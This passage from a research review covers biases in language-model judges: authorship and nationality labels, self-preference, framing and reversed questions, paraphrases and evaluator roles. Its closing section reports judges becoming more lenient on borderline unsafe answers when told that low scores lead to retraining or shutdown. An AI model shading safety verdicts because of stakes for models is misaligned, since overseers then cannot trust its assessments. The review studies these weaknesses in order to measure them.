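Nationality had a larger effect on some topics. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6% overall and 24% on international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. An author's nationality doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, though it may help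 predict the author's opinion.

Judges can favour their own work even when no label identifies it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer medical questions and rank all eight answers. With the names hidden, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges placed them. Revealing the names reduced this self-preference slightly, by 0.094 positions. This doesn't contradict Chae and colleagues' result, because a real model name may affect a judge differently from the words "your own".

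### Why the measured effects differ so much

The response format explains much of the range. Saraf and colleagues tested the same posts and names in two formats. False names shifted the choice of the best post by up to 50 percentage points but changed ratings of its quality by at most 12.

Suppose a judge rates both apple answers 5 out of 7, and a label then adds 0.1 to one of them. The rating barely changes, but a judge that always picks the higher-rated answer will now pick the labelled one every time. The 0.105-point shift in Satla and Nagaraj could therefore decide many close comparisons. A rating scale measures the size of such a shift, while a forced choice shows only whether it changed the winner.

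How much a coefficient changes the probability also depends on the starting probability. Gemini's logit coefficient of 1.897 would add 33 percentage points to a probability of 10%, 37 to one of 50% and 4 to one of 95%.

The size of an effect also depends on which conditions a study compares. Haverals and Martin compared correct names with swapped names, so their result combines a fall of 19.6 points and a rise of 14.7 points, both measured from the unnamed condition. An experiment that compared only one of these conditions with no names would report roughly half as much. The full swap multiplied the odds of the models choosing GPT-4's version by 4.2, which is between the effects of the "Overall Pick" tag on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the authorship and shopping results are closer in odds than in percentages.

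Finally, the labels differ in what they claim and how easily the judge can check it. "Wirecutter's top pick" summarises tests that the agent can't repeat, while an author's name adds little information when the judge can read both texts. A small effect from one kind of label therefore doesn't mean that a judge will resist another.

### Labels around supplied passages

Judge prompts often include other material, such as a reference solution or a sample verdict, and its label can change how a model uses it. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested this with 500 multiple-choice questions, not pairwise comparisons. Before each question, they inserted a false statement such as "The answer is (B)" and varied only the one-word label in front of it. Without the statement, GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% of the questions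 correctly. The table shows how often the model gave the false answer when the statement stood alone, when the statement was part of a short passage, and when the model had to write out the answer instead of a letter.

| Label | Statement alone | In a passage | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Instruction:" | 95.6% | 39.2% | 52.6% |
| "Reference:" | 80.2% | 39.4% | 76.0% |
| None | 72.4% | 29.8% | 15.2% |
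| "Example:" | 11.4% | 23.2% | 5.2% |

Across four models, the gap between the most and least effective labels was 56 to 84 points when the statement appeared alone. When it appeared in a passage, which is closer to how most prompts supply material, GPT-5.5's gap was only about 16 points. The false answer had no effect when GPT-5.5 had to work out arithmetic problems itself.

A sensible reading of the labels explains some of these results, but not all of them. "Example: The answer is (B)" could refer to a different question, so a model has good reason to disregard it, and "Instruction: The answer is (B)" looks like an order to answer B. But Llama 3 8B gave the false answer most often, 88.4% of the time, after the invented word "Zorple:".

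The label on a reference solution could affect how strictly a pairwise judge compares both answers with it. Calling the solution an "example" might lead the judge to give the same text less weight. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, and the effect would probably be smaller when the judge can work out the correct answer itself.

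## How the wording of the question changes the verdict

A judge's verdict can also depend on framing, the wording of the question. The term covers changes that should have quite different effects.

| Change | "Which answer is better?" becomes | Should the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which is the stronger answer?" | No |
| Reversal | "Which answer is worse?" | No, so the judge should now name the other answer |
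| New criterion | "Which answer is easier to follow?" | It may |

A paraphrase can change the criterion by accident. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare mountains, and one of their prompts asks which "stands taller". On its own, this question could have a different answer from "Which mountain has a greater elevation?", because a mountain's height above its base can differ from its elevation above sea level. Their prompt avoids the problem by asking for the elevation in the preceding sentence.

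### Why "worse" may not be the opposite of "better"

A judge may choose the same option when asked "Which is better?" and "Which is worse?", because the first question may lead it to compare merits and the second to compare faults. Suppose lemon juice keeps apple slices white the longest but makes them sour, while salted water works only fairly well but barely affects the taste. Lemon juice could be chosen for both questions, because it has the greater merit and the greater fault. If both methods are good, "worse" also wrongly suggests that one is bad, and a judge might reasonably answer "neither". "Which is less good?" is closer to an exact opposite of "Which is better?"

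*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) treats "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" as two framings of the same stereotype. But "rational" and "emotional" are not exact opposites, since someone can be both. Comparisons of measurable quantities are safer, because if the Nile is longer than the Danube, the Danube must be shorter.

A judge may also pick the same answer when asked which is better and when asked which is worse, because of the answer's position in the prompt. The hypothetical judge in the apple example has a preference of 0.4 for lemon juice and a bias of 1.1 towards the first slot and its label. Asking which answer is worse reverses the sign of the preference but not of the bias, so the judge picks the first answer both times.

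| Question | Lemon juice | Logit for naming lemon juice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | First | 0.4 + 1.1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Which is worse? | First | −0.4 + 1.1 = 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Which is better? | Second | 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Which is worse? | Second | −0.4 − 1.1 = −1.5 | 0.18 |

When lemon juice comes first, this judge usually picks it as both the better and the worse answer, although the wording has no effect of its own. Averaging the logits for lemon juice over both orders gives 0.4 for "better" and −0.4 for "worse", which is consistent. If the judge associated "worse" with the sour taste, and this added 0.6 to the logit for lemon juice, the average for "worse" would be 0.2, and the judge would still favour lemon juice for both questions. A study of reversed questions therefore needs both orders to tell a wording effect from a position effect. GPT-4's tendency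 to choose the first set for both "closer" and "farther" is a real example of this problem.

### Larger or smaller, more or less

Lehmann and colleagues tested exact reversals of a question on ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of rivers, cities, buildings and other things on ten measurable attributes, picking the larger of the two in three prompts and the smaller in three others. The researchers ran each prompt with the pair in both orders, so a preference for one position should largely cancel out.

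The models were generally less accurate when asked for the smaller of the two than for the larger. This gap would arise if they sometimes answered as if asked for the larger one. It shrank as the models got bigger and was negligible for Qwen3-32B. The models usually gave the same answer to the three wordings that asked for the same thing, and the bigger models were more consistent.

These models often had the knowledge they needed to answer correctly. When Lehmann and colleagues asked them for each number separately, the rankings based on those numbers were right more often than the direct comparisons. A wrong answer to "Which river is shorter?" therefore doesn't show that the model has the lengths wrong.

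Including a word in the prompt can also make a model more likely to answer with that word. For *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems, such as how much two people spent. The model had to say whether the second person's total was "more", "less" or "equal". Some prompts were neutral, and others included one of these three words, either in a question ("Did Person A spend more...") or in a statement ("Person A often spends more..."). The researchers tested six models at temperature 0 and counted how often each model's wrong answers were "more", "less" or "equal".

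The word "equal" had the clearest effect. The models rarely gave "equal" as a wrong answer when the prompt was neutral, but the rate of this error rose as high as 94% when the prompt contained the word. Wrong answers also tended to match "more" or "less" when either word was in the prompt, especially in the smaller models. The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 are less consistent. The table shows how often it answered "more" when the correct answer was "less" or "equal", with the added sentence at the start or end of the prompt.

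| Wording | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 26% | 46% |
| Question with "more" | 20% | 20% |
| Statement with "more" | 28% | 25% |
| Question with "less" | 24% | 31% |
| Statement with "less" | 51% | 58% |
| Question with "equal" | 5% | 17% |
| Statement with "equal" | 1% | 2% |

The word "more" barely increased these errors, while a statement containing "less" caused the most. This may be because the added sentence in the examples above describes the first person, but the answer has to describe the second. If Person A often spends less, Person B probably spends more, so a model that answers "more" may be drawing a sensible inference from the statement instead of copying a word. The statement also adds information rather than just changing the wording, although the arithmetic should override it.

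When models worked step by step, most of the error rates fell below 30%. When Shafiei and colleagues also required a fixed answer format, some models did the arithmetic correctly but then answered that the first person spent "less", when the correct answer was that the second person spent "more". So at least some of the apparent reasoning errors were mistakes about which person the answer should describe.

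Lim and colleagues tested reversed questions using BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Each question comes with a short scenario that mentions people from two groups, and the model can choose either group or "Unknown". In the version they used, the scenario gives too little information to choose a group, so "Unknown" is correct for both the favourable and the unfavourable question, even if the two are not exact opposites.

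Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, answers to unfavourable questions were on average twice as biased towards the stereotype as answers to favourable ones. For disability, the bias score rose from 0.6 with favourable questions to 4.9 with unfavourable ones for Qwen2.5-14B, and from −13.3 to 28.1 for Llama 3.2 3B. A negative score means a bias against the stereotype. In a separate test with open-ended requests, however, Lim and colleagues got harmful replies more often when the request used positive wording.

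### Yes/no questions about single items

*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of reversed questions in model judges, though it tested single items rather than pairs. The 14 judges answered each yes/no question in a positive and a negative form, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?". A consistent judge should answer yes to exactly one of the two.

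The four tasks were to judge whether an answer was true, whether a reply gave usable help towards a prohibited goal (a "jailbreak"), whether a text was toxic and whether a sentence was grammatical. The jailbreak task had 300 items and the others 1,000 each. The judges reasoned before answering. For eight of the judges, the table gives the percentage of items on which each gave contradictory answers, and how far each leaned towards yes (+) or no (−) in percentage points.

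| Judge | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
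| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.69 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |

On average, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself least often and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 most often. As with reversal rates, random answers alone can't explain a rate well above 50%. Larger models were mostly more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items and only 4% of the grammar items. A judge's average can therefore hide a serious failure on one task.

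All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models were mixed. These leans account for most of the contradictions, even though they seem small. If Hwang and colleagues measured them from 50%, the share of yes answers a consistent judge would give, GPT-5 answered no to both questions nearly four times as often as it answered yes to both, and Llama 3.3 70B had about the same ratio in favour of yes.

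In one example from the jailbreak task, a judge gave contradictory verdicts on the same reply, each with a plausible reason. The reply, to a request for a phishing email, urged its readers to change their passwords. When asked whether the reply gave concrete guidance towards the prohibited goal, the judge said yes because the reply would trick people into changing their credentials. When asked whether the reply avoided such guidance, the judge also said yes because the reply described no way of capturing credentials.

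The contradiction rates include any changes that would have occurred if the same prompt had been repeated. That matters little for a rate of 66%, but it could account for part of GPT-5-mini's 5.69%. In a pairwise comparison the judge names an option, so a habit of saying yes doesn't directly favour either answer, and these rates can't be read as reversal rates for pairs.

### What a contradictory "yes" means

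A judge that answers yes to two opposite questions may favour the word "yes", the answer printed first, or agreeing with whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these influences from the model's stance, meaning which of two courses of action it prefers. The study ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with various reasoning settings. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas.

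Huang asked whether the model approved of one course and, in a separate prompt, whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" endorses it (the "approve" question), and p₋ the probability when "no" endorses it (the "oppose" question). Then

- p₊ + p₋ − 1 measures the stance, because a pull towards "yes" raises p₊, lowers p₋ and cancels out.
- p₊ − p₋ measures the pull towards "yes", because the stance cancels out.

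For example, a model that endorses the course 80% of the time under "approve" and 40% of the time under "oppose" has a stance of 0.2 and a pull of 0.4.

That pull could still come from the word itself or its position in the prompt, so Huang also varied whether the prompt printed "yes" or "no" first. As with order and labels, the word effect is half the sum of the pulls in the two orders, and the position effect is half their difference.

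When "yes" came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 (−0.70 from the word and −0.21 from position), so it answered "no" about 95% of the time. Printing "no" first would reverse the position effect and reduce the pull to −0.49, or about 75% "no". These estimates rest on fewer usable answers than planned, but the pull is too large to be a minor artefact.

Testing both orders does not separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative answer. Huang therefore replaced the answer words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer, which answer came first and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". Huang calls any remaining preference for the affirmative answer verdict attachment. The table gives the results for three models without reasoning, on a scale from −1 to 1.

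| Model | Pull with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased in the yes/no test, but with neutral labels it chose the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. It also preferred the affirmative answer with the other label sets that Huang tested this way. In the yes/no prompts, a bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled out a bias towards affirming, or the model may respond differently to lettered answers.

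The method assumes that a respondent must either approve of a course of action or oppose it. That is questionable, because someone who is undecided could honestly answer "no" to both questions. The results with the neutral labels A and B are evidence against this explanation for Sonnet 4.5. If it had said "no" because it was undecided, it should also have preferred the negative answer with those labels, but it didn't.

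Huang also measured each model's stance by having it rate the two courses separately on numerical scales, rather than answer yes/no questions. The form of the question affected the answers most when the two ratings were nearly tied. In the equation Huang fitted, the logit for endorsing a course is (θ ± m) / s, where θ is the difference between the ratings, m is the pull from the form of the question, and s is large if the model's choices change only gradually with θ. The sign before m depends on which way the question is put. As in the apple example, the pull changes the verdict only when it is larger than the difference between the ratings.

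A small average bias can therefore have two explanations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly tied on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull from the word, which is good evidence that it is robust. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but it was nearly tied on only three dilemmas, and the fit suggests that two larger pulls in opposite directions cancelled out. A judge tested only on pairs with an obvious winner could also look robust, because few of its verdicts would be close enough for the wording to change.

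### Paraphrases that ask for the same thing

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on paraphrased prompts for 880 items. The judge received each item in two wordings, and each wording twice. In one pair, the first wording asked "Which response to [the query] is better?" and the second told the judge to "pick the stronger response". Nearly all the judges ran at temperature 0.

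The effect of rewording is how often a judge gives the same verdict when a prompt is repeated exactly, minus how often it gives the same verdict when the prompt is reworded. The table shows the average effect for each task, excluding judges that agreed with themselves on fewer than 90% of exact repeats.

| Task | Type of verdict | Cost of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | Score from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
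| Truth of a statement | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | Pairwise | 4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | Pairwise | 3.4 points |

The pairwise tasks had the smallest losses. After allowing for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the loss on either pairwise task exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important in practice. The larger loss for coherence comes partly from the number of possible answers, since it fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the five scores to "high" and "low". A choice between two options can also hide small shifts in the judge's assessment.

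The effect of rewording varied widely between judges. On the choice between responses, rewording lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 0.4 points and Llama 4 Scout's by 13.1. Within the Qwen3 family, the drop was not consistently related to model size. On the relevance task, it was 3.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.4 for the 14-billion one and 3.6 for the 32-billion one.

A judge whose verdicts vary between repeats can look less sensitive to wording than it is. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between responses through a direct connection, it agreed with itself on 96.5% of repeats, and rewording lowered its agreement by 8.1 points. They then ran it inside an agent harness, a program that manages the model's work and here sent the items in batches of 50. Its agreement on repeats fell to 88.1%, and rewording lowered it by a further 1.2 points. The measured effect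 of rewording was smaller in the harness because the judge already changed its verdict more often without a rewording, which left less agreement to lose.

The results also depend on the wordings being equivalent, which no independent rater checked for this version. Bellibatlu and colleagues had withdrawn an earlier version in which one prompt asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "no" meant that it was accurate. The test counted a judge as contradicting itself when it correctly answered both that prompt and its positive counterpart. The apparent rate of changed verdicts was almost the same for every judge, which helped reveal the flaw in the test.

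*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a much larger effect. It compared two prompts on ten pairs of answers, with 20 trials for each prompt and each of two OpenAI judges. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of pair and judge, two with GPT-4o-mini and three with GPT-4.1-mini.

With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%, and even this range assumes the cases are independent, although both judges saw the same ten pairs. Chance probably also explains some of the changes. In the paper's simulations, the majority verdict from 20 trials matched the verdict from all 50 about 97% of the time, so two such majorities would differ in roughly one case in 20 even with identical prompts.

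The two prompts also differ in more than wording. One calls the judge "impartial", while the other asks it to act as a "fair and unbiased evaluator" and adds step-by-step instructions. Those instructions could change how the judge reaches its verdict, so paraphrase alone may not explain the five changes.

*JudgeSense* is the better guide to the usual size of the effect because it has far more judges and items and compares each judge with its own repeats. An earlier pairwise experiment, *Language Model Council* (2024), ran five trials with its original prompt and five with one sentence reworded, in both orders. Its measure of consistency combined all ten trials, so it could not separate the effect of the rewording from chance.

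The larger figure may still be informative about close pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* deliberately used answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When *JudgeSense* tested choices between responses, it used only pairs where a clear majority of human raters preferred the same response, and the raters were unanimous on about three-quarters of these pairs. Brocai and Becker found that changing the order reverses more verdicts on close pairs, and changing the wording probably does too. Part of the difference may also come from the judges, because *JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI model and the two studies therefore have no judge in common.

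## What an evaluator role in the system prompt does

Many judge prompts begin by giving the model an evaluator role, which tells it who it is or how to judge. These roles fall into four kinds, and some give the model a good reason to change its verdict.

| Kind of role | Example | Does it change the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare title | "Impartial judge" | No |
| Claimed expertise | Expert dietitian | Sometimes |
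| Manner of judging | Strict reviewer, supportive teacher | Usually, if instructions come with it |
| Simulated person | A retired nurse who dislikes sour food | Yes |

Calling the model an "impartial judge" should not change its verdict, because anyone who asks for a comparison of two answers already expects it to be fair. An expert role is ambiguous. Telling the model that it is a food scientist could mean only that it should use what it knows about food science, or it could mean that it should adopt a food scientist's priorities, such as putting safety before taste. Telling the model to simulate a person changes the question from "Which is better?" to "Which would this person prefer?", so a model that gives a different verdict is following its instructions rather than making an error.

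*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) sets out similar expectations for models that answer questions. An expert role should not make a model less accurate, an irrelevant detail such as a name or favourite colour should have no effect, and a relevant attribute such as education should have a corresponding effect. In tests of nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, expert roles rarely reduced accuracy, but irrelevant details lowered it by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. The tasks did not involve judging, but the second expectation carries over easily to judges, so giving a judge a name should not change which answer it prefers.

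### How two roles can rightly disagree

Suppose two pupils wrote the answers about cut apples. The lemon juice answer explains that something in the juice slows the browning, but it calls the enzyme that causes browning a bacterium and gives no quantities. The salted water answer gives the correct amount of salt and soaking time, but doesn't explain why the method works. Say the lemon juice answer deserves 2 out of 5 for precision and 5 for understanding, and the salted water answer deserves the reverse.

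If a judge gives precision the weight w and understanding the weight 1 − w, then

score = w · precision + (1 − w) · understanding + c

where c is the judge's general generosity. Lemon juice leads by 3 − 6w, so it wins if w is below 0.5 and loses if w is above it. A strict reviewer with w = 0.8 scores the answers 2.6 and 4.4 (leaving out c) and picks salted water. A supportive teacher with w = 0.3 scores them 4.1 and 2.9 and picks lemon juice. Both have followed their roles correctly.

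The generosity term c cancels out of the comparison. A role that only makes the judge harsher lowers both scores by the same amount, so the winner doesn't change. A role should therefore matter in a pairwise comparison only if it changes the weights or affects one answer more than the other.

The disagreement is no longer legitimate once the prompt specifies the criterion. If the only criterion is which answer contains fewer errors, the teacher should also choose salted water.

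### Six roles in a task with a correct answer

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested six roles on five small open-weight judges. A judge saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. The study used 64,824 solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning.

Each role came with several sentences of instructions. The strict role was a "highly critical academic reviewer" who penalises vagueness and missing steps, and the lenient role was a "supportive teacher" who gives partial credit. The other four stressed practical use, logic, factual grounding and helpfulness. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the judge answered immediately, and the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the six roles.

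| Judge | No role | Strict | Lenient | Gap, immediate answer | Gap, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 | 10.49 | 6.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 | 1.06 | 11.74 |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely depended on the role, while the lenient teacher role lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's by 10.2 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that LLaMA, the weaker judge, started grading whether the attempt was reasonable. Its instructions were also contradictory. The task prompt limited grading to the final answer, while the role called for partial credit, which a choice between "correct" and "incorrect" does not allow. LLaMA's extra mistakes are errors under the task prompt, but some may have come from following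 the role.

Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the role's effect on the judges. When Phi-4-mini reasoned first, its accuracy was 87.61% with no role and 75.70% with the strict role. Reasoning also widened the gap between roles for Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, but narrowed it for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

All six roles raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's immediate answers, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, even though the strict and lenient roles are opposites. The condition without a role had no system prompt, so some of the gain may come from having any system prompt at all. A seventh prompt with neutral text of similar length would have tested this.

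The 0.08 is not evidence that roles hardly affect a good judge in open comparisons. When the task is to match a final answer to a reference, the reviewer and teacher roles give no reason for different verdicts, so a competent judge can ignore both. Two essays or two pieces of advice have no reference answer, so the role may determine how much weight the judge gives each quality. Two roles can also produce equal accuracy even when many of their individual verdicts differ.

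*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) tested evaluator roles on models that rate how relevant a search result is to a query, a task that leaves room for interpretation. Most models' ratings changed little when they were given a role. The roles did not consistently bring ratings closer to human ones, and they moved GPT-4o's ratings further from human ones on queries that needed more interpretation.

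### Strict and lenient scoring

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how strict and lenient prompts affect scores for subjective quality. Six judges scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5, one text at a time, at temperature 0. The strict prompts told the judge to assume that the text had flaws and to give high marks only on clear evidence. The lenient prompts told it to give at least a 3 unless there was an obvious failing. The lenient averages below are the human averages plus the shifts reported in the paper.

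| Scorer | Essays, average score | Summaries, average score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Judge with the ordinary prompt | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge | 3.57 | 4.23 |

Song, Kim and colleagues conclude that leniency has only about a tenth of the effect of strictness because they measure both against the average human score, which the lenient judge's scores happen to be close to. Compared with the ordinary judge, the strict role lowered essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient role raised them by 0.23. For summaries, the strict role lowered scores by 0.26 and the lenient role raised them by 0.29, so the two effects were about equal. However, the ordinary prompt for summaries already described the judge as "strict and consistent", which probably makes the strict role look weaker, and the lenient role stronger, than they would against a neutral prompt.

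For pairwise judging, the ranking matters more than the level of the scores. The strict and ordinary judges' rankings of the essays matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.499 and 0.504. For summaries, the correlations were 0.447 and 0.458. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.54 and 0.21). These results are consistent with strictness mostly changing the term c and leaving the weights alone. They don't show that few pairs would get a new winner, because two different rankings can match the human one equally well.

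In the same study, pairing a strict judge with a lenient one did not make their leanings cancel. The judges in each pair read each other's scores and reasons over four rounds, and their final scores were averaged. The results were 2.90 for essays and 3.83 for summaries, clearly below the midpoints between the separate strict and lenient judges (3.15 and 3.95). The correlation with human rankings also fell, to 0.424 for essays and 0.409 for summaries. The difference in roles explains only part of this fall. Two neutral judges who held the same kind of discussion reached only 0.451 on essays, so about two-thirds of the fall there occurred without any difference in roles. On summaries they reached 0.447, so most of the fall there occurred only when the roles differed.

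### Expert judges compared with specialists

The most direct test of a role in pairwise judging is *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. In one condition, the system prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist. Ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people per field compared the same answers.

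| GPT-4's agreement with | No expert role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Lay people, in each field | 80% | 76% |

The expert role seems to have moved GPT-4's judgements slightly towards those of specialists and away from those of lay people, as it should. But each field had only 25 questions, so one question accounts for four percentage points. Even with the role, GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with one another, which was 75% of the time for dietitians and 72% for psychologists.

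The expert role sometimes reduced agreement on narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer. GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists about clarity fell from 70% to 40%, although this is based on only about ten comparisons. The psychologists preferred short answers because too much information can overwhelm a client, whereas GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the expert role made GPT-4 favour technical detail more.

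Expert roles have a similar effect on models that write answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most elaborate method of assigning expert roles raised GPT-4o mini's average depth score from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5 and lowered its clarity score from 4.90 to 4.55.

GPT-4 also overlooked inaccurate or harmful advice that the specialists spotted. Telling a model to apply a dietitian's standards doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

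The study by Szymanski and colleagues appears to be the only published one that varies the role in a pairwise task while keeping an explicit criterion fixed. It does this in its narrower questions, but has about ten comparisons per criterion in each field, which is too few to measure the role's effect. Its main question asks which answer is "better overall". This leaves the criterion open, and a dietitian may legitimately mean something different by it. The comedian role in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* has the same problem.

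Even for the "impartial judge" of Zheng and colleagues, the effect of the role itself is essentially untested. *The Coin Flip Judge?* changed the role title and the instructions together, so it can't isolate the effect of the title. A proper test would change only the role title, show each pair of answers in both orders and repeat each prompt.

### Choosing as a particular person would

Judgements made in the role of a specific person are easier to check than those made in other roles, because the real person's choice can serve as the correct answer. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave four models a description of someone and asked which of two responses that person had preferred. GPT-4 did best, with an average accuracy of 72.5% across four datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 94.6% on one dataset, where the correct response more or less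 stated a fact from the description, and 59.1% on reactions to upsetting news articles.

Dong and colleagues blame descriptions that contain too little information. For example, you can't infer much about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. People given the same descriptions did only slightly better than GPT-4 on a sample of 300 survey questions (63.3% against 62.3%).

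Their results also suggest that the description sometimes adds almost nothing. GPT-4 chose correctly between chatbot replies in 720 of 991 pairs (72.7%) with the full description and in 723 of 995 (also 72.7%) with only its least informative item, so GPT-4 was probably relying on which reply most people would like. But on opinion survey questions, the full description raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.4%.

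GPT-4's stated confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. When it rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right on 80% of the survey questions and 91% of the chatbot replies. It was that certain in only about one case in seven.

Examples of a person's past judgements may be more informative than a description of that person. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either of two replies or stay neutral. In the best overall set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received eight of an annotator's earlier judgements with the annotator's spoken reasons. It matched 58.1% of that person's new judgements about harmlessness, up from 48.2% without the examples, and 55.8% of those about helpfulness, up from 50.0%. Averaged over all 64 set-ups, the gains were only 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness.

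Some of this was specific to the individual, since examples from the right annotator worked better than examples from someone else, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. Yet the method did not significantly beat always guessing the annotator's most common answer. Annotators who often stayed neutral or disagreed with the others were the hardest to imitate, though a personal judge would be most useful for them.

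When there are no choices from real users to compare with, the only available check is whether judges agree with one another. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judges made pairwise choices on behalf of different kinds of user. They agreed 78% of the time when the user had intermediate skills and 74% when the user was a researcher. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.45 and 0.28 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges could agree because they share a stereotype of researchers, so even high agreement would not show that real researchers would choose the same way.

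### Telling the judge what its scores will lead to

Besides assigning a role, a system prompt can describe the consequences of the verdict. This tells the judge about its situation but not about the answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 single answers "safe" or "unsafe". The baseline system prompt was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." Three other system prompts each added a short note, saying either that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low safety scores would be permanently shut down, or that models with high safety scores would be deployed to millions of users.

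The largest effects were on borderline answers, which presented harmful information as general knowledge. The table shows how often each judge called such answers unsafe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Judge | No note | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

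All nine shifts are towards leniency. The largest on HarmBench, 9.8 points, came from the promise of deployment rather than a threat. Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model would then reach more people. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes these models avoid conflict.

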